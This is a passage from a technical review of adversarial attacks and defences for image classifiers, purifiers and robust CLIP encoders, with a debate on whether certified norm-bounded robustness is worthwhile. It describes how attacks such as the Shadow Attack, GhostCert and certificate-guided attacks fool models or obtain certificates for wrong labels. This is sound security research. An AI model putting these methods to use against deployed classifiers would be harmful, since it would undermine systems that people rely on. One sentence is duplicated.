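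However, all the systems used the same ordinary ResNet-50 classifier, and the attacker had its parameters. The researchers reply that a shared classifier does not make transfer inevitable, because attacks through the mean filter rarely worked against most of the diffusion purifiers. That is true, but it doesn't show that the attack would still work on a different classifier. PGD attacks on this ResNet-50 without a purifier succeeded against other undefended networks only 2.8% of the time at 4/255. Attacks through DDIM might transfer better, but the researchers didn't test a new purifier and a new classifier together. The result therefore applies to a system that protects a publicly available classifier with a secret purifier. The owner of such a system would gain little by switching randomly between these eight purifiers.

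It is also unclear whether the purifiers share a specific weakness. The attack through DDIM searches for perturbations that survive a strong purifier and still fool the classifier. These may also survive a weaker purifier simply because it removes less. This would explain why attacks through DDIM worked on the mean filter while attacks through the mean filter failed on DiffPure. It would not by itself explain why attacks through DDIM also worked on other diffusion purifiers, which may remove perturbations in similar ways.

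The sensitivity maps are weaker evidence here than they are for classifiers. Since some purifiers have no usable gradient, the researchers added random noise of ±16/255 to the image five times and recorded how each output value changed. They labelled a value 0 if it hardly moved, −1 if it always moved the same way whatever the sign of the noise, and +1 otherwise. The maps had a positive cosine similarity for every pair of purifiers, but this can happen by chance if the same label is common in both maps. If +1 fills 80% of each map and −1 fills the rest, the expected cosine is 0.36 even when the positions are random, so a positive cosine is not enough to show that two purifiers are sensitive in the same places.

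### Vision-language encoders

The last family consists of image encoders for the question-answering model LLaVA. The researchers kept the language model fixed and replaced the ordinary CLIP encoder with one of three adversarially trained versions, FARE, TeCoA or SimCLIP. With perturbations of up to 4/255, attacks computed with ordinary CLIP changed at most 0.6% of correct answers from systems with robust encoders. Attacks computed with one robust encoder succeeded against the other two 8.2% of the time on average.

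That rate is low, but white-box attacks on these systems did not do much better, at 13.5%. Between FARE and SimCLIP, transferred attacks were about 90% as successful as white-box ones. The table compares the three families using averages computed from the published results for each pair.

| Family | White-box, 4/255 | Transferred, 4/255 | White-box, 16/255 | Transferred, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
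| Robust classifiers | 30.2% | 5.8% | 84.7% | 37.2% |
| Robust encoders | 13.5% | 8.2% | 34.5% | 30.7% |
| Purifiers, attacked through DDIM | – | 79.5% | – | 100% |

The encoders share the largest proportion of their weaknesses, but they also have the most in common. All three are fine-tuned versions of CLIP with the same architecture, and they feed the same language model. Their common origin can't fully explain the shared weaknesses, because attacks crafted on CLIP itself hardly ever worked on them, even at 16/255. Adversarial fine-tuning seems to have changed all three in similar ways.

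The subtitle's claim is therefore well supported only for purifiers in front of a known classifier. For robust encoders, an attack that succeeds on one often succeeds on the others, but few attacks succeed at a budget of 4/255. For robust classifiers at that budget, an attack that breaks one has little effect on the others. Wang, Zheng and colleagues acknowledge part of this when they warn that "currently stronger robustness families may face the same risk" as attacks improve. The results at 16/255 make this forecast plausible.

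### Two studies of defended surrogates

*Defense That Attacks* (December 2025) reports much more transfer between adversarially trained classifiers. The study compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of 36 architectures, and its transfer test used both versions of four small surrogates and eight larger targets. The attack, momentum integrated gradients, adds up gradients over copies of the picture at 20 brightness levels, from nearly black to normal. With a budget of 16/255, the defended targets kept 48.09% accuracy against attacks from ordinary surrogates and 13.16% against attacks from defended ones.

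The defended models in this study were only slightly robust. They were trained for a budget of 2/255, an eighth of the attack's 16/255. White-box PGD at 5/255 reduced each to below 13% accuracy, so none could be expected to withstand the attack. The study shows that defended models fail together when the attack's budget far exceeds the one they were trained for.

An attacker who knows the architecture of an undefended target may do better with a closely related undefended surrogate than with a defended one. Against an undefended ViT-B, attacks from an undefended ViT-Tiny reduced accuracy to 33.90%, while attacks from the defended ViT-Tiny reduced it to 39.45%. The same happened with two members of the EfficientNet family.

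*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (November 2025) covers more models at smaller budgets. The researchers ran nine attacks on 181 public models, with budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. They took the defended models from RobustBench, a public ranking of defences that uses the same budgets. On average, attackers did better using defended surrogates against defended targets and ordinary surrogates against ordinary targets.

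They then treated the choice of models as a game. The attacker picks an attack and either a defended or an undefended surrogate, while the defender picks a defended or an undefended target. Neither sees the other's choice, and the attacker's payoff is the target's error rate. On CIFAR-10, both sides do best with defended models, and the error rate is 29.47%. If the attacker may use only undefended surrogates, as in most earlier evaluations, the error rate is 16.89%. Such evaluations therefore understate the expected error rate by 12.58 percentage points.

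On ImageNet, the understatement is 4.22 points. There the defender does best by choosing a model at random and using an undefended one 11.73% of the time, because this makes it harder for the attacker to match the target. If the attacker knows which kind of model the defender has chosen, the error rate rises by 0.18 points. The researchers present this as a loss of security from transparency, but it is very small, and on CIFAR-10 it is zero when the attacker can choose among all nine attacks.

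Defended targets were much safer than undefended ones, even against the best matching attack. The highest average error rate for defended targets was 29.47% on CIFAR-10 and 36.49% on ImageNet, compared with 98.43% and 71.09% for undefended targets.

### Why the studies disagree

The table shows how many percentage points the attacks added to the targets' error rates. The 16/255 row uses the results of *Defense That Attacks*. The other two rows use the November study's averages over all nine attacks, with a defended surrogate of median robustness. The column headings give the surrogate before the target.

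| Dataset and budget | Ordinary to ordinary | Defended to ordinary | Ordinary to defended | Defended to defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 33.2 | 8.2 | 1.7 | 4.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 71.4 | 20.9 | 2.5 | 9.0 |
| ImageNet, 16/255 | 45.4 | 51.7 | 16.2 | 51.2 |

Defended surrogates did better against defended targets in every row, and Wang, Zheng and colleagues found the same. The size of the effect varies between studies, mostly because their perturbation budgets differ. Attacks from defended surrogates added four to nine points of error on average at the budgets RobustBench uses to rank models, and 51 points at eight times the training budget. The robust classifiers that Wang, Zheng and colleagues tested fall between these extremes, with average transfer of 5.8% at 4/255 and 37.2% at 16/255. Their models also came from RobustBench, so they were probably more robust than the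 ones trained at 2/255.

The studies differ on which surrogate works better against ordinary targets. Ordinary surrogates did much better in the November study, while defended ones did better in the other two at 16/255. The perturbation budget probably explains much of this difference too. An attack on a robust surrogate has to change features that are hard to alter with small perturbations. With a small budget, it often fails to fool even the surrogate, while an attack on an ordinary surrogate exploits weaknesses that many ordinary targets share. With a large budget, the attack on the robust surrogate succeeds and damages features that nearly all models use.

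Transfer also depends on the choice of targets. AutoAttack examples made on undefended surrogates added 27 percentage points of error to the November study's ordinary ImageNet targets at a budget of 4/255. Wang, Zheng and colleagues found only 2.8% transfer with PGD at the same budget, but their three ordinary targets were large modern networks that differ more from a ResNet-50.

One attack in the November study, LGV, is an exception to this pattern. It trains the surrogate further at a high learning rate before attacking it. Starting from the median defended surrogate, LGV caused an error rate of 91.89% on ordinary CIFAR-10 targets, compared with 29.82% for the next best attack. The researchers believe that the extra training removes much of the surrogate's robustness. If so, LGV was in effect attacking from a slightly robust or ordinary model, the kind that Springer and colleagues found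 to work best against ordinary targets.

### Certified models

None of the three recent studies reports results for a certified model. Wang, Zheng and colleagues tested adversarial training and purifiers, and *Defense That Attacks* tested only adversarial training. The November study mentions certified defences as background and says they are often impractical because they require too much computation. The February 2026 benchmark did include a smoothed model, but it generated its attacks on an ordinary ResNet-50, so it could not show whether attacks transfer between certified models.

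An attack within the radius of a valid certificate can't change the model's prediction, even if it exploits features that models share. But certified models could still share weaknesses beyond their certified radii and on images without certificates. Lipschitz networks limit how much their scores can change when the input changes, and Zhang and colleagues found that networks trained with a penalty on this sensitivity had gradients similar to those of adversarially trained networks. This suggests that attacks may transfer between Lipschitz networks and adversarially trained models, but none of these studies tested this.

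Smoothed classifiers with a diffusion denoiser are the most urgent to test. Like the purifiers, they remove noise from an image and then classify it, and attacks through DDIM already average gradients over several random runs of such a system. Smoothed classifiers may be harder to fool because they take a vote over thousands of noisy copies. Their certificates would not rule out a successful attack at the budget where the purifiers failed, because an L∞ budget of 4/255 on a 224 × 224 image allows a perturbation with an L2 norm of up to 6.1, about twice the largest radius that Hedayatnia and colleagues certify.

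## How well do norm balls match the changes an attacker can make?

Most of the attacks described so far stay within a norm budget, but real attackers don't have to. A shift in colour, a small rotation or soft shading can have a large norm and still look harmless, and no current Lp certificate covers such changes. Norm balls can also be too large. If a ball contains a picture that people would label differently, a certificate for that ball guarantees a wrong answer.

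### Large changes that look harmless

Raising every colour value of a 224 × 224 picture by 5% of the pixel range makes the picture slightly brighter, but the change has an L2 norm of 19.4, more than six times the largest radius at which Hedayatnia and colleagues certify ImageNet pictures. A small rotation also has a large norm, because pixels along every edge switch between light and dark.

Such changes can fool a classifier even if the attacker picks them at random. In *TSS*, Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020) found that random brightness shifts of up to 40% of the pixel range reduced an ordinary ImageNet network's accuracy from 74.4% to 19.6%, and random rotations of up to 30 degrees reduced it to 40.0%. People would notice changes this large but would usually still recognise the object. The paper also cites earlier work in which rotations and shifts greatly reduced the accuracy of models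 trained to resist Lp perturbations.

### Certificates for wrong answers

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020, *Breaking certified defenses*) used large, smooth changes to obtain certificates for wrong labels. Their Shadow Attack has no norm limit. It penalises changes that people tend to notice: abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, a large average change in any colour channel, and differences between the changes to red, green and blue. The result looks like soft shading. Against randomized smoothing, the attack searches for an image whose noisy copies mostly get the same wrong label, since the smoothed classifier then returns that label with a large certified radius.

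The attack succeeded on every picture for which the smoothed classifier did not abstain. A more restricted version, which changes all three colour channels equally, succeeded on 98.5%. The table gives the average certified L2 radius before and after the attack.

| Dataset | Noise level σ | Unaltered pictures | Attacked pictures, wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
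| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, the altered pictures had larger certified radii for their wrong labels than the unaltered pictures had, so a large radius does not indicate that a label is correct. The result is weaker on ImageNet, where the altered pictures had clearly smaller radii than the unaltered ones at the two higher noise levels. However, the researchers tried only ten of the 999 possible wrong labels on ImageNet, and a full search might have found larger radii. Even a radius of 0.38 at σ = 0.5 requires about 78% of the noisy copies to get the same wrong label.

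None of this contradicts the theorem behind the certificates. The certificate for an altered picture x' covers the ball around x', and the original x lies outside that ball. Suppose that a classifier labels x correctly with certified radius r and labels x' wrongly with certified radius r'. The two balls can't overlap, because a picture in both would need two labels. The distance between their centres must therefore be at least the sum of their radii:

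‖x' − x‖ ≥ r + r'.

An attacker who wants a large certificate for a wrong label therefore has to make a large change. A system that certifies every picture it receives has no guarantee against a change this large.

The attack also works on networks with L∞ certificates. Ghiasi and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 networks trained with CROWN-IBP, which combines interval bounds with a tighter relaxation. At a radius of 8/255, the smaller networks correctly labelled and certified an average of 27.9% of unaltered pictures. After the attack, they certified wrong labels for 33.1% of pictures. Some of these pictures probably had certified wrong labels before the attack, since networks certified at this radius mislabel many unaltered pictures.

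### Attacks guided by certificates

Certificates can also help an attacker find smaller perturbations. Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Et Tu Certifications* that an attacker can skip the certified region around the original picture, because it contains no adversarial examples. If the attacker then finds a picture with a wrong label certified to radius r', they can move it by almost r' back towards the original and keep the wrong label.

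The table compares this attack with PGD on smoothed classifiers. The sizes are median L2 lengths over successful attacks.

| Dataset and σ | PGD: success | PGD: size | Guided attack: success | Guided attack: size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 92% | 0.92 | 91% | 0.83 |
| CIFAR-10, 1 | 99% | 1.46 | 96% | 1.26 |
| ImageNet, 0.5 | 82% | 2.05 | 63% | 1.14 |
| ImageNet, 1 | 91% | 3.42 | 52% | 1.43 |

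On CIFAR-10, the two attacks succeeded about equally often, and the one guided by certificates found perturbations 10% to 14% smaller. The ImageNet figures may exaggerate this advantage, because the guided attack failed on many more pictures there. Leaving those pictures out lowers its median perturbation size if they are the ones that need large perturbations.

These attacks also limit how much certificates could improve. A certified radius is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, and any successful attack gives an upper bound. On CIFAR-10, the guided attack typically found adversarial examples at a distance 56% larger than the certified radius, so a better proof could typically enlarge the radius by at most about that much.

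Cullen and colleagues advise model owners to keep certificates and vote shares confidential, because an attacker who knows the vote shares and σ can calculate the certificates. Secrecy can only help against attackers without full access to the model, since anyone with full access can compute the certificates directly.

### GhostCert

The Shadow Attack often needs large perturbations. *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates*, a 2026 conference paper by Vo, Haq and colleagues, gives two ImageNet examples in which these perturbations had L2 lengths of 13.28 and 12.94. The paper's own attack, GhostCert, needed lengths of only 4 and 6 on the same pictures, and its wrong labels had certified radii at least as large as the Shadow Attack's. In the first example, the original picture had a certified radius of 0.40 and the altered one had a radius of 1.23. The inequality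 above shows that no attack could have produced a wrong label with that radius using a perturbation shorter than 1.63.

GhostCert changes only the parts of an image that most influence the classifier, and the altered areas follow the outlines of objects. Like the Shadow Attack, it uses the target model's gradients, so its results do not measure transfer.

The researchers tested 100 correctly classified ImageNet pictures for each model and noise level. Against an ensemble of three smoothed networks at σ = 0.25, GhostCert produced wrong labels almost 100% of the time, compared with about 40% for the Shadow Attack. When the attacks had to produce one particular wrong label, GhostCert succeeded over 80% of the time and the Shadow Attack just over 20%. Both attacks succeeded less often on this second task at higher noise levels.

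DensePure, which removes the noise with a diffusion model before classifying, resisted GhostCert best. At σ = 0.25, the attack's success rate against it ranged from 30% to 100% for L2 budgets between 2 and 10. An L2 perturbation of size 10, spread evenly over a 224 × 224 image, changes each colour value by less than 7/255. Denoised smoothing can therefore fail at perturbation sizes that are common in transfer tests, at least against a white-box attacker.

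Failed attacks can also make a smoothed network abstain. With a budget of 2 at σ = 0.5, targeted GhostCert did so for a single network on 84% of images.

In a user study, participants chose GhostCert's pictures as more natural than the Shadow Attack's 58% to 74% of the time, depending on the budget. This supports the claim that GhostCert's changes are less conspicuous, but it does not show that people would overlook them, because the participants compared two altered pictures.

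### Small changes that alter what people see

A robust classifier should ignore only the changes that leave an input's true label the same. Jacobsen (2019) warned in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that training for Lp robustness can make a model ignore other changes too, which lets an attacker change a picture's true label without changing the model's answer.

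Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, explain why a better choice of radius can't fix a norm that matches human judgement poorly. Let ε* be the size of the smallest change that alters the true label of a picture x. With such a norm, some pictures farther from x than ε* still have the same true label as x. A model that is robust only up to ε* may mislabel those pictures, while a model that is robust beyond ε* must mislabel the nearby picture whose true label has changed. A distance without this problem would have to place every picture closer to all pictures of its own class than to any picture of another class. With that distance, one could classify new pictures perfectly by finding the nearest labelled example, so constructing it is as hard as the classification task itself.

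To test this on MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues wrote a program that alters a digit to resemble a similar-looking digit of another class. It made 100 altered digits at each of two L∞ budgets, 0.3 and 0.4 of the pixel range. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled a mix of altered and unaltered digits. The team counted a change as successful if at least 70% of these people agreed on a new label.

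| L∞ budget | Made by the program | Made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The researchers then tested a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at a radius of 0.4. It gave the original label to 96% of the program's digits at that radius, as a robust network should. But it agreed with the people on only 63% of these digits, and on 12% of the handmade ones, about the rate of random guessing. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed the original label even for pictures where that label was no longer correct. Such pictures violate the assumption in Mangal and colleagues' theorem that perturbations within the radius never change the true label.

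Undefended models were less affected. On the program's successful examples at 0.4, an ordinary network's labels matched the people's 51% of the time, compared with 8% for Binary-ABS, a defence designed for robustness on MNIST. At 0.3, the figures were 33% and 0%, though they are based on only about 20 pictures.

This failure doesn't show up on the test set because MNIST digits are centred, straightened and nearly black and white. In such data, a crude feature can predict the label and also withstand large perturbations. For example, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8 in MNIST but would be of little use for handwriting in general. Training on slightly rotated and shifted digits made the models agree with people more often, but those trained against large L∞ perturbations still did worse than an undefended model.

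It is less clear how much this matters for photographs, where certified balls are much smaller. An L∞ budget of 0.4 lets an attacker brighten a black pixel to 40% grey, while the largest common L∞ radius for CIFAR-10 certificates is 8/255, or about 0.03. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which perturbations of 25/255, about three times that radius, reliably misled people labelling CIFAR-10 pictures. In one of their ImageNet examples, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple took an L2 perturbation of 19, far beyond current certificates. An L2 radius of 3 allows about 33 pixels to change by 30% of the pixel range, which could hide only a very small object.

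The budgets in transfer tests are closer to the size at which a perturbation can change what an image shows. Tramèr and colleagues also cite a perturbation of 16/255 that makes a picture of a cat look like a printed shower curtain, and "shower curtain" is an ImageNet class. Some answers counted as errors at this budget may therefore be reasonable.

### Attacks with no original picture

An unrestricted attack can use any picture that the model labels differently than a person would. *NatADiff* (Collins, French and colleagues, 2025) generates such pictures from scratch with Stable Diffusion, a public image generator. It steers the generator towards pictures of the true class that also contain features of a wrong class, because classifiers often rely on such features as shortcuts.

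The table shows how often three other networks mislabelled pictures made with an ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate. ResNet-152 is undefended, and the other two are adversarially trained.

| Attack | What it changes | ResNet-152 | Defended ResNet | Defended Inception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 2.9% | 3.0% | 5.8% |
| PGD | Pixels, within a norm ball | 5.2% | 4.9% | 8.1% |
| NCF | Colours | 37.3% | 28.2% | 31.2% |
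| ACA | Content of an existing picture | 52.7% | 49.8% | 53.1% |
| NatADiff | Generates a new picture | 72.1% | 65.3% | 66.8% |

PGD barely transferred to any of these networks. NatADiff fooled the defended networks almost as often as the undefended one, so adversarial training in a norm ball gave little protection against it.

The attack probably caused only part of these errors. Collins and colleagues also tested an older method that makes much subtler changes to pictures from the same generator. When this method targeted randomly chosen wrong labels, every network other than its surrogate mislabeled 26% to 40% of the pictures, whichever surrogate it used. Rates this uniform suggest that the networks would mislabel perhaps a third of the generator's pictures without any attack. NatADiff also steers the generator toward both the true class and the wrong one, so the "wrong" label may describe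 something that is in the picture.

Collins and colleagues did not include certified models in this comparison. A norm certificate could not rule out such errors, because there is no original picture to centre the ball on.

### Norm-trained models and unforeseen changes

Training against norm-bounded attacks can still help against other changes. Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019) measured this in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* using eight white-box attacks not seen in training, including adversarial snow, elastic warping, wood-grain patterns and coloured polygons.

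| Model | Clean accuracy | L∞ attack, 4/255 | Average over the eight attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50, trained in L∞ at 8/255 | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-50, trained in L2 at 5 | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% |
| ConvNeXt-base, trained in L∞ at 4/255 | 76.1% | 58.0% | 22.3% |
| DINOv2, no adversarial training | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% |

Norm-based training raised ResNet-50's average accuracy under unforeseen attacks from almost nothing to 10% or more, but most of its robustness to norm-bounded attacks did not carry over. DINOv2, a large network trained on a very large image collection, did best on the unforeseen attacks, though it was much less robust than ConvNeXt-base to the L∞ attack. A ranking of models by norm-bounded robustness can therefore be wrong for other kinds of change.

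Increasing norm robustness can reduce robustness to unforeseen attacks. In an earlier version of the paper, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) scored models on each attack relative to models trained against that attack. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, increasing the L∞ training budget from 4/255 to 32/255 raised the score against L∞ attacks from 72.1 to 88.1, but lowered the average score against six unforeseen attacks from 42.3 to 31.8.

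Results also vary greatly between attacks. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) reports on a model trained against L2 attacks that kept 70.0% accuracy under those attacks and 33.7% under an attack on colours, but only 0.8% under a warping attack. The strongest regularisation setting raised accuracy under the warping attack to 26.2%, but lowered accuracy by about three points both on clean pictures and under L2 attacks.

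The strongest regularisation setting raised accuracy under the warping attack to 26.2%, but lowered accuracy by about three points both on clean pictures and under L2 attacks.

### Certificates for rotation, blur and brightness

One response to this mismatch is to certify robustness to the changes themselves, as Li and colleagues do with transformation-specific smoothing (TSS). TSS can apply a transformation at random strengths and take a vote over the results, whereas ordinary smoothing adds noise to every pixel.

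Brightness shows why this helps. Suppose that each copy of a picture gets a random brightness shift with standard deviation σ, and that a fraction p of the copies get the winning label. The usual argument then covers every brightness shift b with

|b| < σΦ⁻¹(p).

The attacker controls only one number, so the bound does not shrink as the picture gets larger. With σ = 0.4, a certificate for shifts of up to 40% of the pixel range needs p to be about 84%. An L2 certificate for the same shifts on a 224 × 224 picture would need a radius of 155.

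This works because two brightness shifts in a row equal one larger shift. Rotations don't combine exactly, because a rotated picture's pixels no longer fall on the grid, so software has to interpolate between them. For rotations, Li and colleagues therefore return to L2 certificates. They rotate the picture to many closely spaced angles, certify an L2 ball around each result, and prove that every angle in between gives a picture inside one of these balls.

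The table shows results for 500 ImageNet images. The last column gives an ordinary network's accuracy under the strongest attacks the researchers tried. The network's clean accuracy was 74.4%.

| Change | TSS, clean | TSS, certified | Ordinary network, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, up to ±40% | 72.2% | 70.0% | 18.4% |
| Gaussian blur, squared radius up to 36 | 59.2% | 51.6% | 8.2% |
| Rotation, up to ±30° | 46.2% | 30.4% | 37.0% |
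| Scaling, up to ±30% | 50.8% | 26.4% | 49.8% |

For brightness and blur, TSS guarantees far higher accuracy than the ordinary network achieves under attack, but for rotation and scaling it guarantees less. The ordinary network's results are not proofs, but the rotation and scaling attacks probably came close to the worst case, because an attacker who can choose only an angle or a scale has few options.

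Each certificate covers only the named transformation within the stated range, so it gives no guarantee against the Shadow Attack's uneven shading or GhostCert's local changes. Li and colleagues also certify some combinations. For example, certified accuracy was 26.6% against rotation of up to 30° combined with a brightness shift of up to 20% and an L2 perturbation of up to 0.05. An L2 perturbation of that size, spread evenly over the picture, changes each colour value by about a thirtieth of one step in an 8-bit file, so almost any transferred attack would exceed that limit.

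The brightness certificates also assume that colour values can go beyond the normal range. Ordinary image files clip these values at black and white, so a large brightness shift can produce an image the certificates do not cover.

### Certificates for text

Pixel norms have no direct equivalent for text, so researchers count edits. *AdaptDel* (2025) defines the distance between two texts as the smallest number of token deletions, insertions and substitutions that turn one into the other. Tokens are the words or word fragments into which software splits a text. A certificate of radius r proves that r or fewer edits cannot change the classifier's label.

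*RS-Del* (2023) introduced a form of randomized smoothing for this distance, and *CERT-ED* (2024) extended it to text classification with more than two classes. The smoothed classifier deletes each token with a fixed probability q, labels what remains, and takes a vote over many random deletions. If an attacker replaces r tokens, all the replacements are deleted with probability q^r, and the remaining text is then the same as it would have been without the attack. The winning label's share of the vote can therefore fall by at most 1 − q^r. With q = 0.9 and a share of 80%, three replacements leave the share at 52.9% or more, which is still a majority, so the label can't change. With four, the lower bound is 45.6%, so this argument no longer guarantees the label.

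Edit distance has the same two weaknesses as pixel norms. Inserting the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, but a certificate of radius 1 would guarantee that the classifier's prediction stays the same. A paraphrase can keep the meaning but take a dozen edits, which puts it far outside the certified radius.

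## Is certifying norm-bounded robustness still worthwhile?

Norm balls leave out many harmless-looking changes and sometimes include changes that alter the true label. Mangal and colleagues still consider certification worthwhile. They argue that Lp robustness is a minimum requirement for other kinds of robustness and need not reduce accuracy, that nobody can formally define what makes two pictures look alike, and that proofs end the cycle of defences being proposed and then broken. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) reply in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* that certificates do not yet make a model secure. Both sides accept that no perturbation inside a certified ball can change the model's predicted label, but they disagree about how attackers behave and what users will infer from a proof.

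### Is Lp robustness a minimum requirement?

An attacker who can make large changes can also make small ones, so a model must be robust within a small norm ball to be robust in general, provided that every input in the ball has the same true label.

Mangal and colleagues also call Lp robustness the bedrock for other kinds, because certificates for rotations and similar changes use a norm ball to bound the parameters of the change, such as the angle. This is a good reason to study the mathematics of norm balls, but not to define them over pixel values. They also cite findings that Lp robustness improves robustness to other changes. Kaufmann and colleagues' results only partly support this, since DINOv2, which had no adversarial training, did best against unforeseen attacks.

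The argument about similarity is stronger. A defender could train a second network to predict whether two pictures look alike, then certify the classifier against every change that the second network labels as similar. But an attacker could fool both networks at once, so the proof would depend on a second network that nobody has proved reliable. A defender can avoid this problem by certifying against particular changes, such as brightness shifts, or by testing instead. Gilmer and colleagues suggest leaving some kinds of harmless change out of training and measuring accuracy on them afterwards. Such tests give no guarantee, but they can cover changes that no norm ball describes.

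### What do real attackers do?

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product that an attacker could fool only with an indistinguishable change, and found no compelling example. People who stream a boxing match illegally can crop the video to try to get past a copyright filter, because their viewers will tolerate it. Spammers can make a picture from scratch instead of altering an existing one. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works against every model. A subtle change may go undetected for longer, but an attacker who can't find one can still make an obvious one.

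Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network that other researchers had failed to break within its L∞ budget of 0.3. But Gilmer and colleagues reduced its accuracy to 0% by changing only background pixels, which left the digits readable. They also fooled it by drawing randomly oriented lines across the digits, which took a median of six tries and required no access to its weights or training data.

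An attacker can submit unaltered pictures until the model gets one wrong, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. Defences that lower clean accuracy make this easier. The attacker needs about 27 pictures on average against an undefended CIFAR-10 network with 96.3% accuracy, but about two against the AD-CERT network certified at 8/255, which has 53.69% accuracy.

Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper, disagrees with this part of it. He argues that security also depends on whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and shared between models. Transferred adversarial examples can have all three properties, so they may be more useful to an attacker than ordinary mistakes.

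There is little evidence of such attacks outside the laboratory. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) examines allegedly real cases, mostly from the MITRE ATLAS catalogue, and argues that other changes to the systems could have reduced the risk. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites Apruzzese and colleagues, who found no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade intrusion detection. Neither work can rule out attacks that nobody noticed. Attacks now take less skill because Wang and colleagues maintain a public code library of transferred attacks.

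### Does a certificate reveal an attack?

Cullen and colleagues state as a theorem that a certificate may cover a correct or an incorrect label, so one cannot tell from its existence whether the input has been attacked. Their example is a classifier that gives every input the same label with a fixed expectation of 0.75. With smoothing noise of σ = 0.5, every image would have a certified radius of 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.75), or about 0.34.

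The example illustrates that a certified label can be wrong, as the definition of local robustness already implies. Brau and colleagues add that certifying correctness would require the true label at run time, which no current method comes close to providing.

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) reports that randomized smoothing certified 70.06% of ImageNet images at an L2 radius of 0.14, but only 56.08% were both certified and correctly labelled, so about one in five certified labels was wrong.

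However, the constant classifier does not show that certificates fail to protect a model. No attack can change its answer, so attacks cause none of its errors. A test set would also reveal its poor accuracy, because its certified accuracy on ten equally common classes would be only 10%.

A defender does not always need to detect attacks. If a picture is certified and the attacker stayed within the certified radius, it has the same label as the original, as Cullen and colleagues accept. Their theorem therefore matters mainly for attackers who exceed the radius. These attackers can get wrong labels certified, as the Shadow Attack did.

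Cullen and colleagues also overstate what a missing certificate reveals when they argue that the only reliable information a certificate can currently offer is its absence. About 30% of the ImageNet pictures in the smoothing test had no certificate. If 1% of inputs were attacks and all of those lacked certificates, about 97% of the inputs without certificates would still not be attacks.

### Can certificates reduce security?

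Cullen and colleagues fear that the word "guarantee" will lead users to neglect other protections, and that certification will become "security theater". They compare certification with differential privacy, a method that limits what published statistics reveal about individuals. Researchers have studied how explanations of differential privacy affect users' confidence, but Cullen and colleagues cite no comparable study of people who use robustness certificates, so the concern is plausible but untested.

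They also consider the reply that partial protection is better than none, and answer that false confidence could divert effort from better measures. That is a reason to describe certificates carefully, but not to stop developing them. Most of their proposals are compatible with Mangal and colleagues' position. The proposals include comparing the computing needs of different methods, testing on more varied data, writing code that others can audit, and explaining what a radius means for a particular dataset. A radius of 2, for example, might cover many other pictures in one dataset and none in another.

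They also worry that certificates help attackers, as they did in the certificate-guided attack from 2024. The perturbations it found were still outside the certified radius. A pure transferred attack can use the target's certificates only if the owner publishes them, so Cullen and colleagues' advice to show them only to trusted users is sensible and easy to follow. Restricting access doesn't hide everything, because a system that abstains on uncertified pictures reveals which ones failed certification.

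### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

Mangal and colleagues argue that there is no inherent trade-off if pictures of different classes are always at least 2ε apart. A simple two-class construction shows why. Let d_A(x) and d_B(x) be the distances from x to the nearest real picture of class A and of class B, and define the score

s(x) = (d_B(x) − d_A(x)) / 2.

The classifier outputs A if the score is positive and B if it is negative. A perturbation of length r changes each distance by at most r, so it changes the score by at most r. For a real picture of class A, d_A is zero and d_B is at least 2ε, so the score is at least ε and no perturbation shorter than ε can change the label. The same holds for class B. This classifier is therefore perfectly accurate, robust and easy to certify.

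It also needs every possible picture of both classes, which nobody has. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that a function with these properties may be hard to learn and may need a larger network than robustness alone requires. They cite evidence that standard datasets are well separated, but the loss of accuracy in practice is still large. The largest LipNeXt network trained for a radius of 36/255 has a clean accuracy of 57.0% on ImageNet, compared with 80.4% for the undefended network in the *PubDef* comparison.

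Also, even when real pictures are separated from each other, the ball around one can contain images with a different true label, as happened with the altered MNIST digits at large radii.

### Training, testing and run time

Training with a loss based on certified bounds pushes a network towards functions that a fast certifier can handle. Mangal and colleagues consider certification useful mainly when combined with such training. On a small ResNet trained adversarially instead, leading verifiers given up to five minutes per image finished on at most 80% of images.

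After training, the model's owner can measure its certified accuracy on a test set. This is a lower bound on the model's accuracy on that set under any attack within the certified norm bound, including attacks nobody has invented yet. In that sense, certification ends the cycle of attack and defence. The owner only has to run this test once, so even slow methods are practical.

At run time, the system can return only certified predictions and send the rest to a person. This approach requires a fast certifier, so Mangal and colleagues prefer Lipschitz networks to smoothing.

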